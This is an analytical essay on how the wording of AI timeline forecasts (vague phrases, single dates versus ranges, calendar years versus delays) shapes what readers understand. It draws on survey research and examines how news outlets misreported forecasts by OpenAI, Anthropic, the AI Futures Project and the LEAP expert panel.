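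In *Interpretations of aftershock advice and probabilities after the 2013 Cook Strait earthquakes*, Doyle, McClure and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 200 people who had been in the south Wellington area. Adding an "anchoring" time window reduced the bias for a forecast of aftershocks within a week, but did not remove it for a forecast covering up to a year. The lead author, Emma Hudson-Doyle, told the NZ Herald that people who "discount" the nearest days put off preparing.

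In a forecast about AI, however, favoring later years is not always a mistake. If an eruption is equally likely every year, the first one is more likely to come in year 1 than in year 10. The chance of a new technology arriving in a given year can rise for a while first. For example, a forecaster with a lognormal curve (median 6 years, sigma 0.8) could fairly say that the milestone will "probably arrive within ten years", because she gives that a 74 percent chance. Her probabilities for individual years are:

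| Year | Chance of arrival in that year |
|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1% |
| Year 4 | 11% |
| Year 10 | 4% |

Readers would be right to think the milestone is less likely to arrive in year 1 than in year 10. But those who take the sentence to mean "in about ten years" expect it too late, because the forecaster gives it an even chance of arriving within six years.

This suggests that "by 2040" is a poor way to report a median of 2035. The statement is true, and a cautious writer might prefer it because it is more likely to prove right, but some readers will think the expected date is 2040. The hazard studies used numerical periods, so it is unclear whether people who read "in the coming decades" also picture the later decades.

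### What research on probability words adds

Researchers have studied words for probability much more thoroughly than words for time. The best-known example comes from *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) by Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office of estimates in the 1950s. A 1951 intelligence estimate had called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favor. The official was startled because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

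Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20. Because the phrase was vague, they had approved the same sentence without noticing that they disagreed about whether the attack was likely. A joint statement that AI will automate research "in the near future" could hide a similar disagreement, with each signatory thinking of a different decade.

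One remedy is to define the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90 percent and "very unlikely" for one below 10 percent. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (2009), Budescu, Broomell and Por gave people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the words conveyed. Their answers were consistently closer to 50 percent than the official definitions are.

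Their answers also varied a great deal, and this variation correlated with their ideology and their views on climate change. This supports the idea that people interpret vague words in light of what they already believe. Although the evidence is only correlational, it is more direct than the surveys of when people expect AGI, because it concerns how people interpreted the same words.

In *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how 25 samples of people, across 24 countries and 17 languages, interpreted the IPCC's probability terms. People's interpretations were closer to the official meanings, and they distinguished the terms more clearly, when the numerical range appeared in the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", than when it appeared only in a separate guide. The pattern was much the same in every country,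 although many answers still fell outside the official ranges.

The same approach would be easy to apply to time. A writer could put "in the coming decades (2040 to 2060)" to define the phrase with numbers. Given the climate studies, it is reasonable to expect that readers' interpretations would then vary less. The benefit could be larger for time than for probability, because a probability must lie between 0 and 100 percent, while a wait has no upper limit and so leaves more room for disagreement about what a vague phrase means.

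### "Can happen" and "will happen"

Forecasters often say that something in AI "could" arrive by a certain year. In *Can > Will* (2013), Karl Halvor Teigen and Petra Filkuková compared statements about what "can" happen with statements about what "will" happen. Speakers used "can" for extreme outcomes, near the top of the range of possibilities, while readers thought an outcome that "can" happen was fairly probable, although neither group was misusing the language.

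When writers pick an extreme date, it is usually the earliest plausible one. The forecaster with the six-year median gives the milestone a 10 percent chance of arriving within about two years, so she can truthfully say that it could arrive by then. If her readers take this to mean that it is fairly likely to, they will expect it years before she does. A journalist who changes "could" to "will" turns a 10 percent chance into a firm prediction.

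This mistake works in the opposite direction to the bias about time windows. "Could arrive within two years" may make people overestimate the chance of arrival in that period, but also imagine the arrival near its end. These findings come from separate experiments, so they don't show which effect would be stronger when the same sentence produces both. Giving the probability would at least address the overestimate, because "a 10 percent chance within two years" leaves much less to interpret than "could".

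### Vague words and false precision

The argument for vague wording is that an exact date can imply more knowledge than anyone has. The 2023 AI Impacts date of 2047, for example, combines the results of two question formats, which gave dates of about 2040 and 2057. "In the coming decades" covers both results and won't lead anyone to plan for one particular year. It also stays true if the survey team changes how it analyzes the answers.

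A vague phrase may also be the honest choice for someone who has no number in mind. A researcher who believes only that automated research is neither imminent nor centuries away will name a year if asked, but the year may mean little. Different answer formats produce very different dates, which would not happen if people were reporting a figure they already had.

The usual alternative to a vague phrase is a range rather than a single date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that people should spread their expectations over many years because well-informed experts still disagree. A forecaster can express that uncertainty with a numerical range such as "somewhere between 2030 and 2060". This is as uncertain as "in the coming decades", but readers can see that the forecaster takes 2030 seriously, and they can check the range against events.

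*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, using statements about subjects such as unemployment. People recognized the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range. The statements described present facts, where people may expect more certainty than they do from a forecast about AI, so the result may not carry over exactly.

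A range can also mislead if it comes without a probability. LEAP's median expert gave AGI only a 50% chance of arriving "between 2039 and 2065", even assuming it arrives this century. Without that probability, the range sounds like the earliest and latest possible dates.

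## What changes when readers are given a specific date

A specific date can affect when readers expect AI to reach a milestone, how much they worry about it, and what they want governments to do. One of these can change without the others. A software engineer might accept that AI will take over coding by 2030 but not worry, because she plans to retire in 2029. Her colleague might be very worried but still oppose a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone), because he thinks the country can't afford it. An experiment therefore has to measure all three separately.

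### An experiment with three dates

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. They randomly assigned people to read that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that saw no date. Each text described experts' predictions that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

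Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about job loss and their support for several policies. The table draws on the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) and the university's longer account of the study.

| Outcome | Reading any of the three texts, compared with the control group | Reading a nearer date, compared with a later one |
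|---|---|---|
| When people expect automation | Slightly sooner | No meaningful change |
| Worry about job loss | Modest increase | No general increase |
| Support for basic income, limits on automation or job retraining | No change | No change |

UC Merced's longer account says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, while the abstract says they generally did not increase concern. The longer account also says that only the 2060 text raised worry significantly, which fits the abstract better.

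This result is odd if people worry about losing their own jobs, since anyone over 30 in March 2024 will be at least 66 by the end of 2060. Menon and Zhang suggest that the distant date may have seemed more credible than a claim that AI would take people's jobs within two years or so, but they did not test this explanation. The three texts may also have had similar effects, and only one reached statistical significance by chance.

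If the control group read nothing about AI and jobs, the list of threatened professions, rather than the dates, could have caused the increase in worry. Separating the two effects would require a group that read the same text without a year.

GovAI's *Trend across time* describes an earlier American survey that asked people whether they agreed that automation and AI would create more jobs than they eliminate. The survey randomly varied whether the statement mentioned 10 years, 20 years, 50 years or no timeframe. Agreement seemed to rise slightly with longer timeframes, but the differences were not statistically significant. About a quarter of each group answered "don't know".

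The survey team found this puzzling, because people who expect AI to take over more and more work should be gloomier about longer periods. They suggest respondents may have expected disruption in the next 10 years and then a recovery. The median respondent gave a 54 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence within 10 years. Many respondents may therefore have thought the worst would happen within even the shortest period.

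Policy preferences seem hard to change even when the message isn't about dates. Zhang concluded in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) that the threat of automation does not change people's policy preferences. One reason may be that many people already want the government to act. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found widespread pessimism about AI's effect on jobs and substantial demand for government intervention. Someone who already strongly supports job retraining can't score much higher after reading that AI will arrive in 2030.

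Boffa and colleagues also counted signatures on real online petitions, which take more effort than ticking a box in a survey. They were studying why AI has not become a polarizing political issue and did not test different timelines. But it would be useful to add petitions to an experiment like Menon and Zhang's, because a date might lead people to act on a policy they already supported.

### Why timing could still matter

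The three dates had similar effects partly because people barely changed their expectations. Suppose a reader expects automation in 2045 and moves a tenth of the way toward any date she reads. A text that gives 2026 moves her expectation to early 2043, and one that gives 2060 moves it to mid-2046. The dates in the texts are 34 years apart, but the resulting expectations differ by only 3.4 years. Even if worry depended strongly on the date people believed, a difference this small might have no visible effect.

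The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people react to reading a date than of how they would react if they believed it. Reading a short text that gave a near date did not alarm Americans much in 2024, but the same people might respond quite differently if they came to believe the date, perhaps after seeing AI do their work.

It could also have missed small effects. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. When about half of people give a particular answer to a yes-or-no question, the difference between two groups of that size has a margin of error of 5.6 percentage points, so a true difference of three points could easily go unnoticed. Combining the three groups of readers and comparing them with the control group reduces the margin to 4.6 points, which makes an overall effect somewhat easier to detect than a difference between two dates.

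Each person also saw only one date. Ebert and Prelec (2007) argue in *The Fragility of Time* that people naturally give too little attention to how far away an event is, but give it more when something makes time salient. In their first experiment, some people valued a future sum of money at a single date, while others valued it at several dates. The valuations depended more on the date when people could compare several. In other experiments, telling people to attend to time or showing them a visual cue had the same effect, and time pressure had the opposite effect. Instructions and cues about the amount of money made little difference, apparently because people notice money anyway.

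Ebert and Prelec describe this with a formula for how much weight people give to something that happens after *t* years, as a fraction of the weight they would give it today:

f(t) = exp(−(at)<sup>b</sup>)

*a* measures impatience, and 1/*a* is the boundary between the near and the far future. *b* measures sensitivity to time. When *b* is 1, the weight falls by the same percentage every year, as in the standard economic model. When *b* is close to 0, people treat almost all times after today alike.

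The table applies the formula to the three dates in Menon and Zhang's texts. The values are only illustrative and use a boundary at 10 years (*a* = 0.1).

| Date in the text | Years from 2024 | Weight if sensitive to time (*b* = 1) | Weight if insensitive (*b* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 | 82% | 48% |
| 2030 | 6 | 55% | 41% |
| 2060 | 36 | 3% | 27% |

A reader who is insensitive to timing gives 2026 less weight than a sensitive reader does, but gives 2060 much more. The weights for 2026 and 2030 differ by 27 percentage points for the sensitive reader and by 8 for the insensitive one. If seeing only one date makes people insensitive to timing, comparing separate groups will make timing look less important than it would to someone who saw all three dates.

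Ebert and Prelec studied money, restaurant meals and goods from an online store, so their result may not apply to fears about AI. Their result also doesn't mean that Menon and Zhang chose the wrong design, because someone who reads one news article usually sees one date, much as Menon and Zhang's participants did. An official who compares a plan for 2030 with a plan for 2060 sees both dates, and may care much more about the difference.

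### Near events and distant ones

Menon and Zhang based their study on construal level theory, which concerns how people think about events at different distances. In *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman propose that people picture a distant event through a few abstract features that seem to capture its essence, and a near event through concrete and incidental details. If so, the abstract features should influence people's responses to distant events more than to near ones.

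Someone who reads that AI will automate research in 2060 might think of "machines doing science". If the date were next year, she might think about which colleagues would lose their jobs and who would check the machines' results.

Menon and Zhang did not find that a nearer date made people worry more or want more government action. Both effects are commonly inferred from the theory, on the reasoning that a nearer date makes a threat feel more real. Menon and Zhang note that other research has also found that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it.

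But under the theory, a near threat is more frightening than a distant one only if its details are worse than the abstract idea. "Mass unemployment" is alarming in the abstract, but the details may reassure a nurse who knows that her hospital takes years to install new software, so a distant date could worry her more. The stronger response to 2060 might therefore be consistent with the theory, although credibility explains it at least as well.

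The texts may also have weakened the contrast the theory depends on. Each named specific professions, so even people who read about 2060 had concrete details to think about. Researchers could test the theory more directly by asking participants to describe the arrival of AI in their own words, then checking whether those given a later date wrote more abstractly and whether this affected how worried they were.

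### "In 2042" and "in 16 years"

A writer can give the same date as a calendar year or as a number of years from now. Research on choices about money suggests that this matters. *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) found a "date/delay effect", in which people were more willing to wait for a larger payment when they saw its calendar date than when they saw the length of the wait.

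In the first experiment, 90 students at the London School of Economics made four choices between a smaller payment and a larger, later one. In one choice, some students could take £370 on 26 September 2003 or £450 on 25 June 2004. Others chose between the same amounts in 4 or 13 months, or in 17 or 56 weeks. Waiting nine months for the extra £80 is equivalent to earning about 30 percent a year. On average, students chose the later payment 59 percent of the time when they saw dates, 27 percent when they saw months and 19 percent when they saw weeks.

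The effect also appeared when real money was at stake. In an experiment with 60 students, Read and colleagues promised to pay two of them according to one of their choices. Students who saw dates chose the later payment 65 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for students who saw delays.

The same pattern held when people filled in a missing amount or time to make two payments equally attractive. Their answers implied a preference for the later payment 48 percent of the time when timing was given as dates and 24 percent when it was given as delays. Read and colleagues think a delay draws attention to the wait, while a date draws attention to the payment's arrival and what it will be worth then.

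A later study by DeHart and colleagues (2015) found the same effect. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, college students chose between a small reward today and a larger one later, with the wait shown as a calendar date, a number of days or a number of "units". They were more patient when they saw a date.

An article published in 2026 could give the latest AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence by saying that researchers see an even chance of it "in 2042" or "in 16 years". If the date/delay effect applies, a reader who sees "in 16 years" will think more about the wait and give less weight to the outcome.

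Suppose a reader discounts the future by 3 percent a year when she sees a date and by 6 percent when she sees a delay. If she thinks AI will cost her $10,000 in 2042, she would pay at most 10,000/1.03<sup>16</sup>, or about $6,200, today to prevent the loss after reading "in 2042". After reading "in 16 years", she would pay at most 10,000/1.06<sup>16</sup>, or about $3,900. She expects the same loss in the same year in both cases, so survey questions about her timeline alone would not reveal the difference.

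These discount rates are invented, and nobody appears to have tested the effect with AI forecasts. In the first four experiments by Read and colleagues, the longest delay was five years. They also offered people a guaranteed sum of money, whereas a forecast concerns an uncertain event that readers may fear. Menon and Zhang used calendar years in all three texts, so their results can't show whether giving delays instead would have had a different effect.

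Giving readers both the date and the delay might not help. When Read and colleagues showed students both, they chose the later payment 21 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for students who saw only the delay and 40 percent for those who saw only the date. Adding "16 years from now" to "2042" may therefore get much the same response as leaving out the year.

A calendar year has the advantage of not going out of date. "In 16 years" means 2042 in an article from 2026, but someone who reads the article in 2030 and overlooks its date will think it means 2046.

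### A single year or a range

There seems to be no published experiment comparing a single year with a range in AI forecasts. The same survey could be reported as "2042" or "between 2030 and 2060", but readers of the range might settle on its beginning, its middle or its end. The range could also lead people who would dismiss a flat prediction of 2030 to accept that year as possible, though skeptics could just as easily take 2060 as confirmation that there is no hurry.

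An experiment could test this by asking people when they expect the milestone, how worried they are and which policies they want, then showing them either a single year or a range and asking again. This would measure how much each version changed their answers. Some participants could see several forecasts side by side, to test whether people respond to differences that they overlook when reading a single article.

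## How published timelines are worded and misreported

Most people learn about AI timelines from company announcements and news articles, which often leave out a forecast's milestone, date, probability or condition. Sometimes the company or researcher never gave the missing part, and sometimes a journalist dropped it. Journalists also sometimes compare two figures that measure different things.

### What AI companies have said

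OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives a date for an automated AI researcher but none for full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes a conditional statement about 2027, and in May 2026 The Decoder reported odds from Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, relays the views of some researchers at AI companies.

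| Speaker | Milestone | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher that works under human supervision | March 2028 | None given | None attached to the date |
| Anthropic | AI capable of tasks that take a person weeks | 2027 | "Could" | The trend continues |
| Jack Clark | AI that builds its successor with no human involvement | By 2027; by the end of 2028 | About 30%; about 60% | None reported |
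| Some AI company researchers | Automated AI R&D | "Soon" | None given | None given |
| OpenAI | Full recursive self-improvement | None given | None given | Depends on keeping human control and on democratic choices |

Clark's statement is the most complete. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, he gives a 30 percent chance of arrival before 2028, 30 percent during 2028, and 40 percent later or never. His median is then around the end of August 2028, assuming every month of that year is equally likely. If no such AI exists when 2028 begins, his figures imply a 43 percent chance (30/70) that one arrives during the year.

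OpenAI's date is about five months before that median, but the two don't conflict. OpenAI's automated researcher would have human supervisors, while Clark's milestone requires AI to work without people. OpenAI could meet its target date even if Clark's milestone were still years away.

Anthropic's statement depends mainly on the condition that the length of task AI can complete keeps growing at the same rate. If it does, anyone can calculate when that length will reach weeks. It is uncertain whether the growth will continue, and Anthropic writes "could" without giving a probability that it will.

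Anthropic's separate prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 has a similar gap. Redwood Research points out that some statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, use wording such as "we expect", which suggests a probability above 50 percent, while others do not. Redwood predicts that Anthropic's forecast will clearly have proved wrong by the middle of 2027, but warns that outsiders may not know until later if companies don't release their most powerful systems quickly.

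The word "soon" in the table probably means within the next few years, but readers need context to infer that. The AI Futures Project reported in April 2026 that these researchers expected automated AI R&D sooner than the group did. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030.

OpenAI is harder to criticize for not giving a date for full recursive self-improvement. The company writes that it does not yet know how to get there safely, and that whether to proceed at all should depend partly on public decisions. It could still give a conditional forecast, such as when it expects to have the technical ability.

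### Goals reported as forecasts

OpenAI announced the March 2028 date on a livestream in late October 2025. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* used the phrase "aiming to build", and almost a year later Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* used "hopes to have". Both phrases present the date as a goal. But a writer at The Information presented it as a forecast, calling it a "very specific prediction" by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

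Whether a date is a forecast or a target affects what a reader can learn from it. If a forecaster gives dates by which she thinks each milestone is 50 percent likely, about half of the milestones should arrive by those dates. A company can set a target that it expects to miss, and OpenAI has not published how likely it thinks it is to meet its March 2028 target.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its earlier goal of an automated "research intern" on time. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* reported that the whole project was therefore "on schedule", but one success is limited evidence of that. Suppose a reader thinks OpenAI is equally likely to set targets with an 80 percent chance of success or targets with a 40 percent chance. After one success, she should consider the more reliable kind of target twice as likely as the other. Her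 estimate of the chance that OpenAI meets its next target rises from 60 to only about 67 percent, even if she assumes that target is no harder than the last.

Replacing researchers is probably much harder than building an AI research intern. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't set a success rate or limit human help. By OpenAI's count, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents produced, and a system that replaced researchers would need to do a lot of it. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and calls its measurements preliminary.

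News reports also differ on what OpenAI is promising. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, describes an AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously, while Fortune (2026) describes one that can set its own research questions. OpenAI's September post describes a system that works under human supervision. If AI does everything except choose the questions in March 2028, OpenAI could announce success, while Fortune's readers would reasonably conclude that it had missed the target.

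OpenAI also had a commercial reason to name an early date. On the same livestream, it presented plans for $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure, which is easier to justify if automated researchers will soon use it. Ambitious dates can also attract investors and staff. These incentives are a reason for outsiders to give the date less weight than a forecast from someone with no commercial stake, though the date could still be right.

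The AI Futures Project has also heard such claims from company researchers in private, so marketing probably doesn't fully explain them. The group gives the claims some weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it would happen by then. It doesn't give them much weight because many other researchers have longer timelines.

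### How the press exaggerated a change in *AI 2027*

When the group published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the year in the title was the one Kokotajlo thought most likely, while his median forecast was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that the group tried to describe what it thought most likely on the large questions, then had to fill in details it considered unlikely. He recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent probability to the specific goals the AIs have in the story. The group could therefore consider the scenario a good guide to the future while thinking that many of its details, including the year, were probably wrong.

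The group published a new model at the end of December 2025, and several newspapers then reported that it had delayed its forecast. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* correctly described 2027 as the year the group had considered most likely for AI to automate coding. It then compared that year with the new model's dates, the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. The article mentioned a delay of "about" three years, although it also reported that the original scenario had superintelligence arriving in 2027, seven years before the new date.

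The Independent also quoted Kokotajlo's statement that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". An attentive reader could have inferred that 2027 was the wrong starting point, but the article did not give the medians needed to correct the comparison.

In *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) responded on 27 January to articles in the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, the Daily Mirror and Inc. They objected that some of the articles implied the group had been confident about 2027. All except Inc also compared the old mode with the new model's output and treated that output as Kokotajlo's view, although it used Lifland's estimates. The Washington Post also compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new medians.

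The AI Futures Project also published both men's past medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. With these, a reader can compare like with like:

| Forecast | April 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | 2028 | December 2030 | about 2.5 years later |
| Lifland's median for AGI | 2031 | January 2035 | about 3.5 years later |
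| Superintelligence, as the Independent reported it | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years later |

The newspapers correctly reported that the forecasts had moved later, but the dates in the Independent imply a change two to three times as large as the one either man made.

A newspaper that compares a forecaster's mode with her median can report a delay even if she hasn't changed her mind. In the earlier lognormal example, where the median wait is six years, the apparent delay would be about three years.

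The newspapers used a date from the group's website, which showed what the model produces when every input is set to its median. That date can differ considerably from the median of many simulations. For example, suppose AI has to pass through two independent stages, each with a median length of one year and the same chance of ending at every moment while it lasts. Adding the medians gives two years, but the median of the total is about 2.4 years.

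The forecasters' own estimates can also differ from the model's results. In January, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought progress after automated coding was too slow in the model because it left out the automation of hardware research and the wider economy.

The group accepted that the mistake was easy to make, since it hadn't displayed its new mode or its old medians prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's estimates by default and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword.

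Voss (2026) still repeated the error and made it worse. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* says that Kokotajlo had moved his median for AGI "from 2027 to 2034". This presents the old mode as a median, and a model's date for superintelligence as Kokotajlo's own date for AGI.

Voss published the article on 12 October, nine months after the revision it describes. By then the forecasts had moved in the opposite direction. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also shifted earlier by about a year and a half. Anyone who took the headline as current would have been wrong about both the size and the direction of the latest change.

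### Vote shares reported as probabilities

Even the organization that runs a survey can misdescribe its results. In the first wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) gave panelists three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030, labeled slow, moderate and rapid progress. It told them to consider what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

In the slow scenario, AI can review research literature as well as a capable PhD student and do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and human-run laboratories still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes every human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks.

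FRI asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the general level of progress. The experts' average answers were 23 percent for rapid and 28 percent for slow, which leaves 49 percent for moderate. FRI originally reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario, but the question had not asked how likely each scenario was.

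In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, a critic objected that an expected share of votes is not a probability. If an election model predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote, her chance of winning could be 80 or 90 percent.

People with different beliefs can also give the same answer. Suppose Ana is certain that 23 percent of the panel will choose "rapid" and the rest "moderate". Ben thinks there is a 23 percent chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid" and a 77 percent chance that nobody will. Both expect "rapid" to get 23 percent of the vote on average, but Ana sees no chance that it will win the most votes. If Ben gives his single best guess instead of an average, he will answer zero. The published percentage does not show which belief the experts had.

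One of the FRI report's authors, replying in a personal capacity, defended describing the results as probabilities. The author explained that settling a question by the panel's later judgment lets FRI reward accurate forecasts even when no measurement can decide the outcome. That is a good reason to ask the question this way, but it doesn't make a vote share a probability.

FRI had changed the wording by early December 2025. The revised report said that the average expert expected 23 percent of panelists to say that AI most closely matched the rapid scenario. The critic credited another writer, titotal, with persuading FRI that it had made an error.

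The critic had also complained that even the "slow" scenario required a lot of progress. None of the options described AI stagnating, so the list might have led panelists to treat substantial progress as the minimum. The report's author replied that panelists only had to choose the best match, so anyone who expected less progress could choose "slow". Other LEAP questions covered a wider range, and some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

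This part of the dispute is unresolved, because answers to one version of a question can't show how people would have answered another. The critic overstates the slow scenario by calling it "nearly AGI or AGI outright", since AI in that scenario rarely solves hard problems in new ways. But the scenario combines abilities that may arrive years apart. Claude Mythos Preview had passed the eight-hour programming level on METR's tasks by March 2026, though freelance jobs may be harder. The critic notes that Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots of the kind described until mid-2032. A panelist in 2030 may have to decide whether the programming or the robots matter more, and her choice will be little evidence of when AI can do research.

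### How a survey loses its date and definition

In November 2026, the Spanish-language site ViveUSA reported that 2,778 AI researchers saw a 50 percent chance that machines would surpass people at every possible task by 2047. This is the 2023 AI Impacts survey's result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The article gives the survey's date, October 2023. It also gives the much later date of 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL), whereas six of the seven academic articles that Adamczewski checked gave only the HLMI date.

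The ViveUSA article does not mention the December 2024 survey, which AI Impacts had published two months earlier. That survey's dates are 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. A reader of the article would think that researchers expected to wait 21 years for HLMI, when the latest survey implied 16. ViveUSA also reported that the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier since the 2022 survey, which readers could easily mistake for the most recent change.

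ViveUSA also changed the definitions. It left out the survey's requirements that machines cost less than people and work without human help, and it introduced the FAOL result by asking when AI could replace all jobs. The site explained the gap between the two dates by saying that jobs won't necessarily disappear as soon as machines surpass people. That is true, but it can't explain the gap if respondents followed their instructions, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

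Campanella (2024) wrote in Project Syndicate, only a few months after the survey, that nearly 3,000 experts gave a 50 percent chance that "artificial general intelligence (AGI) capable of beating humans at any cognitive task" would arrive by 2047. The figures are correct, but he replaced HLMI with AGI and left out physical tasks, which makes the milestone easier to reach. He doesn't give the year of the survey or the FAOL date alongside this forecast. A reader in 2026 could compare it with LEAP's forecast for AGI, which also excludes physical work, and think that two groups of experts had answered much the same question.

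An old survey can look new partly because academic publishing is slow. Grace and colleagues released their preprint in January 2024, and the journal version came out in 2025. When ViveUSA cited the journal in late 2026, the answers were three years old. Reporting when people answered, rather than the publication date, would prevent most of this confusion.

### Rewriting a vague sentence as a forecast

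"AI will soon be able to do AI research" contains a rough milestone and a vague date. A writer can't complete it by choosing more precise words, because the missing information has to come from an actual forecast. Here is the sentence rewritten to report Lifland's forecast of November 2026, with the added information in italics:

> *In November 2026, Eli Lifland gave at least a 50 percent chance that, by the end of 2027,* AI will be able to do AI research *so well that a company would rather replace all its human researchers with AI than have the world's best human researchers working without AI, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown.*

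| Information | In the vague sentence | What the writer had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | "do AI research" | The comparison with the world's best human researchers |
| Date | "soon" | By the end of 2027 |
| Probability | "will" | At least 50 percent |
| Condition | Missing | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Forecaster and date of the forecast | Missing | Eli Lifland, November 2026 |

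"At least" is necessary because Lifland gave only the year of his median. If the median falls in the middle of 2027, his probability for the end of that year is higher than 50 percent. The forecaster's name matters too, because Zvi Mowshowitz would put the probability of the same milestone somewhat below 50 percent. The month of the forecast lets a reader check whether Lifland has changed his mind since, as he did several times in 2026.
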